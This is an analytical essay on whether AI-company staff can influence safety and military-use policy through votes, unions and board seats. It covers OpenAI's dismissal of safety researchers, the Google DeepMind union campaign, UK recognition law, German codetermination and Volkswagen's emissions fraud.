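Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reconstruction by The Wall Street Journal, describes what followed. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research who had helped METR with the investigation, of passing on OpenAI's secrets. Some of the three had messaged him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set the messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

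OpenAI maintains that it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had violated its policies more than once. It also said using Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the dismissals.

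The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself.

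Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks this record justifies suspicion but accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it can't easily make public.

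The dismissals could affect a staff vote whichever side is telling the truth. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but an employee who does not know which rule the three broke can't be sure she is following it. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included clear rules on working with outside safety groups. Publishing such rules would reassure staff more than another statement that the company welcomes criticism.

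OpenAI and its rivals also have a commercial reason for secrecy. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026, it excluded the design of its models because of the risk of leaks. But some safety questions are about those designs. Staff would need to know how a model works to vote sensibly on whether to adopt one that reveals less of its reasoning, and telling thousands of people would make a leak much more likely. An elected committee with full access might be better suited to vote on such questions than the whole workforce.

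### What the law protects

British law limits agreements like DeepMind's. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe it is in the public interest and tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A worker who only thinks her employer accepts too much risk may find it hard to meet that test.

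Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use contracts to prevent reports, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

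These laws help a worried employee reach an official, but they do much less for people voting on a company's safety policy. California's list of recipients leaves out journalists, outside safety groups and ordinary colleagues. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt would therefore appear to fall outside it, and a safety researcher who sent a worrying test result to everyone entitled to vote could not rely on this protection. A salesperson who saw the result would not be among the protected employees. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. For a ballot on a model's release, a company would have to make a similar promise in writing, state which test results and incident reports every voter may read, and let voters discuss them before voting.

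## Whether a staff majority can bind the company

Google employees have fought management over military uses of AI since 2018. They won a written pledge that year, but Google dropped it in 2025, and some staff at Google DeepMind in London now want a trade union that could negotiate a stronger pledge. Their campaign is probably the closest that staff at an AI developer have come to a binding vote. However, British law may let them force Google to negotiate over pay and hours but not over its military contracts.

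### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to find objects of interest in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against their company's part in it, and a few resigned. Google left the project in 2019. After the protests it also publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

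Staff achieved this without a vote or any legal right to one. Management presumably decided that avoiding conflict with staff it could not easily replace mattered more than one contract. The promise was secure only as long as management held that view.

Alphabet removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Google's AI leaders argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Because Google had written the promise alone, it could remove it without anyone else's agreement. If the company had agreed in 2018 that only a staff majority could weaken the text, management would have had to win that majority first.

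Maven continued with other contractors after Google left, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that US forces used it for targeting in the Iran war. The fraction of an avoided risk that rivals put back, $r$ in the earlier model of private stakes, seems to have been high here. The protest changed Google's own policy substantially but may have prevented much less harm than the signers hoped.

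### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reported that seven AI companies had reached similar agreements. According to The Information, as cited in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the agreements rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto what the government does with their models. The department itself therefore judges whether its oversight is appropriate.

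More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Thousands had signed in 2018, when the company was about half as large. The drop may reflect weaker opposition, since some objectors left and newer recruits joined a company already known for military work. Protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Other employees may have stopped believing that petitions work. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind employee said management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures.

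Google kept the agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, as saying the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI and cloud companies. She added that Google still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Management and its critics therefore agree on these two limits, but disagree about who should enforce them and about other military work.

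### Anthropic's refusal

At Anthropic, management took the restrictive side and refused terms like Google's because it wanted firm limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Anthropic's executives set this policy without a staff vote, and on these two uses they chose roughly what protesters at Google were asking for. This suggests that a company's policy can depend more on who runs it than on whether staff have a vote. The executives may have expected their researchers to object to the Pentagon's terms, or even to leave, but they could equally have acted on their own convictions.

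In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the same two uses. Both companies later signed agreements with the Pentagon. Like "Pacing the Frontier" after it, the letter had signatories from more than one company but could not bind any company. An employee who signed it might still have hesitated to vote for her company to refuse alone, since the government had just shown how expensive that could be.

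The risk of a government penalty also limits what any internal vote can achieve. A staff majority at Google could in theory bind management to refuse a contract, but it could not stop the government from punishing the company, and voters who own shares would pay part of the cost. If a company ignored that risk when it asked staff for their views, their answer might not hold up in the first real dispute.

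### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The union drive began after Alphabet removed the weapons pledge. In spring 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, which would make the union the staff's official negotiator, and 98 per cent voted yes. Engadget dates the vote to April, but the CWU's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates it to May.

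Only union members took part in the DeepMind vote, although some headlines reported that the company's staff had voted to unionise. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. The union has not published how many members it has at DeepMind. If it had 100 members among 1,000 eligible staff, 98 per cent support would mean at most 98 people, and the views of the other 900 would be unknown.

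An active union with hundreds of supporters can still be far from a majority, so a guess about how the rest of the staff would vote could be badly wrong. In November 2026, staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted on recognising a union after four months of meetings between the union and management. According to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, they rejected recognition by 1,163 votes to 381 on a turnout of 93.2 per cent. The workforces and the issues were different, so the result doesn't predict how DeepMind staff would vote.

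DeepMind's organisers want four main things:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

On 5 May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly and gave it ten working days to respond. Google declined, but offered talks through Acas, a public body that helps to settle workplace disputes. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and those who did not.

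On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes in England, Scotland and Wales. According to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, the application covered about 1,000 staff, all in product-focused roles. On 1 December, when the ballot had not yet been held, Steinhorn put the number at 1,200. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that earlier in November Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, speak to Google staff across the UK. The agreement allows Prospect to recruit members but does not give it the right to negotiate for them.

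### What UK law requires

The Committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications made since 30 October 2026. The table gives the main steps. The Committee can extend most of the deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10 working days | The union writes to the employer, which can accept, refuse or offer talks |
| Talks | 20 working days, or longer if both sides agree | The two sides negotiate, often with help from Acas |
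| Application | 10 working days | The Committee checks, among other things, that at least 10% of the workers concerned belong to the union |
| Bargaining unit | 20 working days to agree, then 10 for a decision | The two sides, or failing them the Committee, settle which workers the union would represent |
| Ballot | Within 20 working days of the appointment of an independent organiser | The union needs a majority of the votes cast |
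| Bargaining method | 30 working days to agree, then 20 with the Committee's help | If the two sides still disagree, the Committee imposes a method |

If more than half of the workers in the unit are union members, the Committee recognises the union without a ballot. But it must hold a ballot if it thinks doing so would help industrial relations, or if it has good reason to doubt that those members want the union to negotiate for them. The union has ten working days before a ballot to call it off. If every stage takes its full time, DeepMind's staff might not vote until late February 2027.

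The ballot became easier to win on 6 April 2026. Until then, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole unit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the second condition, as *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains, and *Statutory Recognition* no longer includes it. In a unit of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 votes in favour. Under the new rule, if 600 people vote, 301 votes in favour are enough, which is just over a quarter of the unit. The 381 supporters at Rockstar would have won under this rule if 380 or fewer opponents had voted.

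Without the old condition, a small, committed minority can win recognition for everyone. Organisers at DeepMind hope more than half of the staff will vote. The law no longer requires this, but it would make the result harder to dismiss.

The choice of bargaining unit can decide the outcome before anyone votes. Suppose the unions have 150 members in a unit of 1,000. If Google persuaded the Committee that the right unit had 2,000 workers, membership would drop from 15 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and the application would fail. The Committee must consider both sides' views, but it must give priority to whether the unit is compatible with effective management.

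Later hiring, however, cannot change this electorate, because only people who were in the unit on the day the Committee received the application can vote. Those who leave lose their vote. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union effort, resigned in October over Google's military contracts. Her resignation brought the campaign publicity, but it also left the campaign with one fewer vote.

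A union that loses cannot try again with the same group of workers for three years. The same bar applies once the Committee has accepted an application, even if the union later withdraws it. This could matter at DeepMind. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the two unions already had an application concerning Google UK before the Committee in 2025. The bar would apply to the new application only if the Committee accepted the earlier one and regards the two groups of workers as substantially the same.

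### Whether bargaining can reach military contracts

Even a large majority in the ballot would not end Google's work for the Pentagon. Recognition through the Committee entitles a union to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. It can negotiate over anything else only if the employer agrees. In May Google said it had refused to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn's sources inside DeepMind say management now argues that staff may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

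Management has the better case on the text of the law. The unions used the same three words in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which asked staff to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

Courts have read those words fairly broadly. The airline Jet2 did not want to negotiate with its pilots' union over how it drew up rosters. In a 2017 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal sided with the pilots because rosters plainly affect hours. A weapons contract affects what engineers make, which would be much harder to classify as a matter of hours.

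The right to refuse work may be easier to connect with pay, because the union could propose that nobody lose salary, a bonus or shares for declining a military project. Google could reply that the proposal is really about the assignment of work. No court appears to have decided such a case for AI researchers.

Recognition also requires an employer to follow a bargaining procedure, but not to reach an agreement. If the Committee imposes a bargaining method, a court can order Google to follow it, but Google can attend every meeting and still say no. British law presumes that any agreement the two sides reach is not legally enforceable unless it is in writing and states that it is enforceable. An individual right to refuse work could become part of each employee's contract, and she could then enforce it herself. A promise about the whole company's customers would be much harder to write into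 her contract. The right to refuse is therefore the demand that staff could most easily make binding, but it would change company policy least, because Google could give the refused work to someone else.

Google could agree to negotiate over more than the law requires, and staff could strike to press it to do so. Strikers are now protected from unfair dismissal however long the strike lasts, according to the government's *Trade union requirements*. But this protection covers only lawful strikes, which must be over a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term letting members refuse such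 work, though later judges doubted that a union could turn a political demand into a trade dispute so easily. A strike by DeepMind's staff for a right to refuse work would therefore be more likely to be lawful than a strike to end Google's contracts.

A majority for the union would be weak evidence of a majority for all four demands, because the ballot asks whether staff want the union to negotiate for them and does not mention the military. An employee might vote yes for fear of redundancy, or vote no despite hating the Pentagon deal. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes an earlier recognition drive at Google UK that was about the layoffs of 2023, reorganisations and pay. The union could poll the whole unit on each demand before negotiating.

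### How close the demands are to public opinion

Polls on military AI are only a rough guide, because answers depend on the type of weapon and on what rivals are doing. In August 2018, shortly after the Maven protests, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked about 2,000 US internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes and 39 per cent said no. When Brookings added that adversaries were already developing it, 45 per cent said yes and 25 per cent said no.

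Opposition to weapons that choose their own targets is stronger. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries about these weapons at the end of 2020, for a campaign that wants to ban them. Sixty-two per cent of respondents opposed them, as did majorities in Britain and the United States. Both polls predate the present generation of AI and the wars in Gaza and Iran, so opinion may have changed since.

| Staff demand | Google's position | Evidence on the public | Who is probably closer |
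|---|---|---|---|
| End US military use | Keep the agreement | Americans lean towards military AI if adversaries are developing it (Brookings) | Management, for Americans; unknown for Britons |
| End Israeli military use | Keep the contracts | Neither poll asked | Unknown |
| Restore the weapons and surveillance promise | Rely on the limits in the Pentagon agreement, without a veto | Majorities in both countries oppose autonomous weapons (Ipsos) | Staff on autonomous weapons; unknown on other weapons and surveillance |
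| Create an independent ethics body | No announced agreement | Most Americans distrust both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate them (Pew) | Staff |
| Let employees refuse work | No announced agreement | Neither poll asked | Unknown |

The organisers' first demand is at the extreme end of the range of opinion. It would stop the Pentagon from using a language model even to translate documents or schedule repairs, and an American who fears autonomous weapons may not object to either use. A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative help makes a war cheaper and faster. This is a serious moral argument, but probably a minority view in the United States.

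The third demand is harder to judge because Google nominally accepts part of it. Its agreement bars autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which sounds close to what most people want. But the department alone decides what counts as appropriate, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who distrusts both companies and the government, so staff are probably closer to the public than management is on enforcement. The old promise also covered weapons that a person fires, and the Ipsos poll can't be used to judge public opinion on those.

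The ethics body has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. Pew's respondents were talking about AI in general, and people who distrust companies and governments might also distrust a committee, depending on who appointed it.

A negotiated compromise could come closer to public opinion than either side's position. As an illustration, suppose that on a 0 to 10 scale of restrictions on military use, management is at 2, the organisers are at 10 and the public is at 5. Meeting all the organisers' demands would move policy from 3 points away from public opinion to 5 points away. Any settlement between 2 and 8 would bring it closer, and one at 5 would match public opinion exactly. A union that has to bargain may therefore serve the public better than one that can dictate policy. The organisers may also demand more than the median member of staff wants, in which case a vote of the whole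 unit would already move the staff position towards the middle.

It is also unclear which public's preferences should count. The voters work in London, the company is American, and the contracts serve the American and Israeli militaries. Most British people might oppose a contract that most Americans support, and polls in the two countries would leave out the people most exposed to the weapons, who live elsewhere.

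### Where staff power comes from

Because the law gives staff little control over contracts, their influence depends mostly on what Google would lose without them. DeepMind's researchers have rare skills, and Steinhorn reports that its human resources team worries so much about departures that the company has had no layoffs in years. Replacements also take time to train, and the models may have changed by the time their training ends.

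Resigning is the simplest way to use this power, but one person's exit does little harm to a large company. Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned six months later. The deal stayed in place. Steinhorn reports that by December Google was looking to amend its contract terms on criticism by former staff, but it had little to lose by giving those up, and defending them was embarrassing.

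Staff have much more leverage when they can threaten to leave together, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. Those employees had another employer ready to hire them, and the board could meet their demands within days. Objectors at Google are in a weaker position because they are a small part of the workforce and most of the large companies that might hire them have also signed with the Pentagon.

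Strikes let people withhold their work without giving up their jobs. DeepMind's organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but refuse to do anything likely to improve Gemini or other main products. Strikers would give up less than if they walked out, and management might find the strike hard to prove, because a researcher who withholds good ideas for a month looks much like one who has none. But it would take longer to hurt the company, since customers would notice only when the next model disappointed them.

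A simple calculation shows what a strike has to achieve. Let $V$ be what the disputed contract is worth to the company, $C$ the weekly cost of the strike if nobody else does the strikers' work, and $a$ the fraction of that work which others can do. A management that thinks only about money gives in when it expects the strike to last more than

$$T=\frac{V}{(1-a)\,C}$$

weeks. If the contract is worth $200 million and the strike costs $20 million a week, $T$ is 10 weeks when nobody can replace the strikers. When others can do half of the work, it is 20 weeks, and the strikers may run out of savings or patience first. DeepMind has about a dozen offices outside London, and a British union cannot call out the staff in most of them, so $a$ would start well above zero.

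### What automated research would change

AI systems could raise $a$ further by doing part of the strikers' research. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

Anthropic has published the most direct measurements of how fast this is happening. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If 26 per cent of DeepMind's work could continue without its researchers, and nobody else could do the rest, the strike in the example would have to last 13.5 weeks instead of 10, and at 80 per cent it would have to last 50 weeks.

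But the 26 per cent is a poor estimate of $a$. It includes work that Claude led under human supervision, and supervisors can strike too. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it sells the product being rated. The figure also covers only one company in one month. DeepMind may divide its work differently, and the most valuable research may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

Supervising AI agents could make some employees more powerful. Suppose agents do the work of a hundred researchers, and ten of those researchers oversee them. If the ten stop, all of the work stops, unless management lets the agents run unwatched, which would be reckless after the Hugging Face attack. The other ninety would have lost most of their leverage, even if they kept their jobs and votes. Management would have reason to listen to the ten, whose views on safety might be far from the median employee's.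 It could also choose them partly for their loyalty.

Staff who expect automation to weaken their bargaining power have a reason to use it now to win rights that will outlast it. For example, a union contract could give an elected committee a veto over any weakening of the weapons policy. The veto would still apply after AI had taken over most of the research, if the contract was legally enforceable and Google could not let it expire. But Google would have to agree to the veto, and it has less reason to do so as automation makes strikes easier to withstand.

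## What happened in other industries where workers vote

Workers at large German companies have elected some of their directors for decades, and in a few industries workers own the company. No leading AI developer gives its staff that much power, so the evidence on whether staff votes protect outsiders has to come from these companies, and there is little of it. Worker votes seem to make jobs somewhat more secure, and they may reduce pollution near factories. Few researchers have measured harm to people further away. Volkswagen, where workers were unusually strong on the board, committed one of the largest environmental frauds on record.

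### How German codetermination works

Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the executives. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026).

Employees' representatives hold half of the seats but less than half of the power, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. If a board of 20 splits 10 to 10, it votes again, and if it ties again, the chair casts a second vote and the shareholders win 11 to 10. The employees' representatives can win only if at least one shareholder representative joins them. But they can see the board's papers and question the executives, which ordinary employees can't.

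After the Second World War, the Western Allies tolerated the return of worker participation in Germany because they hoped it would stop industry from collaborating in another war effort, according to *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gelter, 2016). But Gelter doubts that employees generally restrain a company to protect outsiders. As in Roemer's model of public bads, employees can gain from pollution much as shareholders do, because their jobs and careers may depend on it.

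### Effects on wages, investment and jobs

The best studies of worker directors use sudden changes in the law, which leave similar companies with different boards. In 1994 Germany abolished the one-third rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded shortly before the cutoff of 10 August with those founded shortly after. To account for any differences due to age alone, it makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

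Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and their results rule out an increase of more than about 4 per cent. Companies with worker directors also had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 per cent larger than companies without them. Critics had long predicted that investors would instead put less money into companies with workers on the board, because workers could claim part of the return.

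Finland introduced a milder system in 1991. Workers in companies with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation, in a form they could negotiate with the company. If the two sides could not agree, workers could fill a fifth of the seats on the board or the management group, whichever the company chose. VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* reports that workers in about 15 per cent of the companies covered use this fallback, while in 40 per cent they negotiate something else, such as an advisory panel.

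Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared Finnish companies that had more than 150 employees before the law with companies that had fewer, before and after it took effect. Labour productivity rose by about 7 per cent more in the larger companies. During a severe recession, their workers were about 2 percentage points less likely to lose a job and end up out of work, a reduction of 14 per cent. Wages rose by about 2 per cent, although this was only marginally significant. The change had no measurable effect on profit margins, sickness absence or how often people left for another employer.

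These studies measure wages, investment and job quality, not public safety. A company could pollute more or sell more dangerous products without changing these results. The Finnish study found no improvement even in workers' own health.

For an AI developer, the gain in productivity could work against caution. Regular meetings between staff and directors might bring an engineer's warning to the board sooner, but they might also speed up work on the company's next model. The net effect on safety depends on what staff use the meetings for.

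Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small because worker directors are nearly always outnumbered, many European workplaces already consult staff informally, and unions and labour law already deal with many of the same problems. The first reason would also apply to any minority of staff directors at an American AI developer, and researchers there probably have plenty of informal influence too. But few of them have a union, so formal seats might add more than they did in Germany. Still, a recent study of worker directors in large French companies found similarly small effects, even though relations between managers and workers are much more hostile in France.

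### Pollution near the factory and far from it

Works councils offer more direct evidence about effects on outsiders. *Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (Askildsen, Jirjahn and Smith, 2002) compared manufacturing plants with and without a works council in the German state of Lower Saxony, controlling for size, industry, age of machinery and many other differences. The data came from interviews with plant owners and managers, covering 1993 to 1996. The survey began with 1,025 plants, and 709 remained in its last year.

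The table shows how much more likely a plant was to make each kind of investment, in percentage points. About one in six councils were "active", meaning they dealt with environmental questions.

| Investment | Share of plants that made it | With any works council | With an active council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure to reduce pollution | 55% | +8 | +13 |
| Cleaner production process | 23% | +9 | +7 |
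| Filters and purification | 30% | +8 | +18 |
| Waste handling and recycling | 34% | +10 | +18 |
| Environmental training for staff | 20% | +7 | +12 |
| Environmentally friendly products | 11% | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The first five investments mostly benefit people who work at the plant or live near it, while the benefits of a greener product go to customers and people elsewhere. Askildsen and colleagues explain the difference by who is exposed to the smoke. Workers and their families often live close to the plant, whereas the owners may live in another region or can afford a house upwind. The views of manual workers seem to have mattered too, since plants with a larger share of manual workers were more likely to clean up production and less likely to introduce greener products.

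A small calculation shows why this would happen if workers considered only themselves. Let $B$ be the total harm that a measure avoids, $f$ the fraction of that harm that would have fallen on the voters, and $C$ the part of the cost that they bear through lower wages or fewer jobs. They support the measure if

$$fB>C.$$

Suppose a filter would cost workers €500,000 and prevent €10 million of harm, including €1 million to them and their families. They would vote for it. Suppose a cleaner product would cost them the same and prevent €50 million of harm across Europe, but only €50,000 of that to them and their families. They would vote against it, although it would prevent five times as much harm.

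The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but far from conclusive. Managers reported only whether each kind of investment was made, so the study can't show how much pollution fell. Works councils exist only where employees ask for them, and workforces that organise may differ in other ways that also lead to cleaner production. The estimate for greener products was also positive, but too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on pollution measures.

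Management's attitude made a large difference. Where managers thought that involving workers was useful, an active council was associated with a 23-point higher chance of investing in filters. Where they did not, the estimated effect of an active council was negative for every kind of investment. Only the result for waste was statistically significant, and it rests on about 1 per cent of the observations. A council may therefore have little effect on an AI developer whose executives are determined to release a model.

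Worker directors are also associated with stronger environmental policies. Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-level codetermination*, built an index of how strong codetermination was in German companies. Companies with higher scores were more likely to adopt substantive policies, such as targets for reducing pollution, but no more likely to make symbolic gestures, such as joining the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business. This is encouraging because it suggests that worker directors care about more than the company's image. But companies may not meet the targets they set, and a good reputation for sustainability can be wrong. The Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen first among carmakers in September 2015, about a week before its emissions fraud became public.

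Employees who own shares are in a position closer to that of AI developers' staff. Lee et al. studied American listed companies from 2009 to 2016 and found better environmental performance where many employees owned shares. As they expected, they also found some evidence that unions strengthen this link. The results are evidence against the simple view that owning shares makes employees tolerate more pollution. However, the link may exist because well-run companies both give shares to more employees and pollute less. An employee with a modest shareholding in a listed manufacturer also has much less to lose than an early recruit at OpenAI or Anthropic.

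### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars kept their emissions low during tests but released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. At least 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016) by Elson, Ferrere and Goossen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. About 590,000 of them were in the United States, where the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

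Workers had more power on Volkswagen's board than the usual German rules give them. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024* describes a supervisory board of 20, with ten employee representatives and two members appointed by Lower Saxony, the company's home state. If those twelve vote together, they outvote the other eight without needing a tie-breaking vote. A special law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory. The ten employee representatives can therefore block such a decision by themselves, but they had no comparable veto over how the company tested its engines.

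The fraud began among engineers. One of them, James Liang, admitted that in about 2006 he and others realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American standard, and wrote software to cheat instead, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*. Volkswagen admitted in the statement of facts accompanying its own plea that some lower-level engineers raised concerns in autumn 2006, and that a supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught.

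How much the supervisory board knew remains disputed. The Systemic Justice Project's *Lie of Emission* quotes Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, telling Congress that the software "was not a corporate decision", but he had an obvious reason to say so. The Oman Observer's *VW pleads guilty, pays $4.3bn in US dieselgate* reported that the people indicted alongside the company's plea were heads of divisions or supervisors. Prosecutors later charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who has denied wrongdoing. Ferdinand Piëch, a former chairman, reportedly told German prosecutors that he had warned several board members early in 2015, including the head of the works council and the premier of Lower Saxony. They denied it. Even if he did warn them, the cheating had already gone on for years, so his account is not evidence that worker directors approved the software.

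Elson, Ferrere and Goossen argue that the board failed because growth served all its members. Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, and the union and the state government wanted jobs. The Porsche and Piëch families held 50.7 per cent of the votes but only 31.5 per cent of the equity, so they would bear less than a third of the loss if growth proved unprofitable. Good oversight needs some distrust between a board and its executives, and on this view nobody on the board had a reason to distrust them.

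One episode supports part of their argument. In spring 2015 Piëch tried to remove Winterkorn, but Lower Saxony's premier and the leader of the works council both backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. Worker representatives could therefore help decide who ran the company, and they used that influence to protect a chief executive under whom employment had grown. When the fraud came to light that September, the former head of the union IG Metall led the supervisory board, which was responsible for oversight, though he had been its interim chairman for only a few months.

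The evidence that protecting jobs leads to cheating is much weaker. An article on the site of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticises labour and the state for protecting Volkswagen's 72,000 German jobs, but finds no evidence that their power led to the diesel fraud. Companies without worker directors have faced similar accusations. In 2023 Cummins, an American engine maker, agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $1.7 billion over alleged emissions cheating in pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing. Hundreds of German companies also give workers half the board seats, and most have had no comparable scandal.

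Bodie (2019), in *Worker Participation, Sustainability, and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same case. He blames dictatorial leadership and a cosy relationship between management and labour leaders. Below the board, Volkswagen was still a traditional hierarchy, and he thinks that giving workers power at every level would have made the company more honest. The engineers' objections in 2006 fit his account better than Elson's, because the engineers knew what the software did and thought it wrong, but the decision was their supervisor's. A vote among those engineers might have stopped the fraud, or they might have given in to the same pressure to launch the car.

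Volkswagen shows that worker directors can hold half of a board, with a friendly government beside them, and still fail to protect the public from a serious harm, though it does not show that worker directors cause fraud. An AI developer could easily repeat that failure. If its staff directors and investors both want the share price to rise, a dual-majority board requires approval from two groups that would approve for the same reason. Staff directors would be more useful if researchers had the right to bring them a disputed test result directly, without going through the manager who wants to release.

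### How worker cooperatives vote

In a worker cooperative, no outside shareholder can outvote the staff, so its decisions show more clearly what the staff want. The plywood cooperatives of Oregon and Washington, which flourished in the mid-twentieth century, are among the best studied. Each member had one share and one vote. Members elected a board, usually from among themselves, and the board hired a manager.

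The economists Ben Craig and John Pencavel compared these mills with conventional ones in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992). When the price of plywood fell, conventional mills mostly laid people off, while the cooperatives cut everyone's pay and kept their members in work. The members accepted this sacrifice to protect each other's jobs. The comparison covers pay and employment, but not the mills' air pollution or the safety of their plywood.

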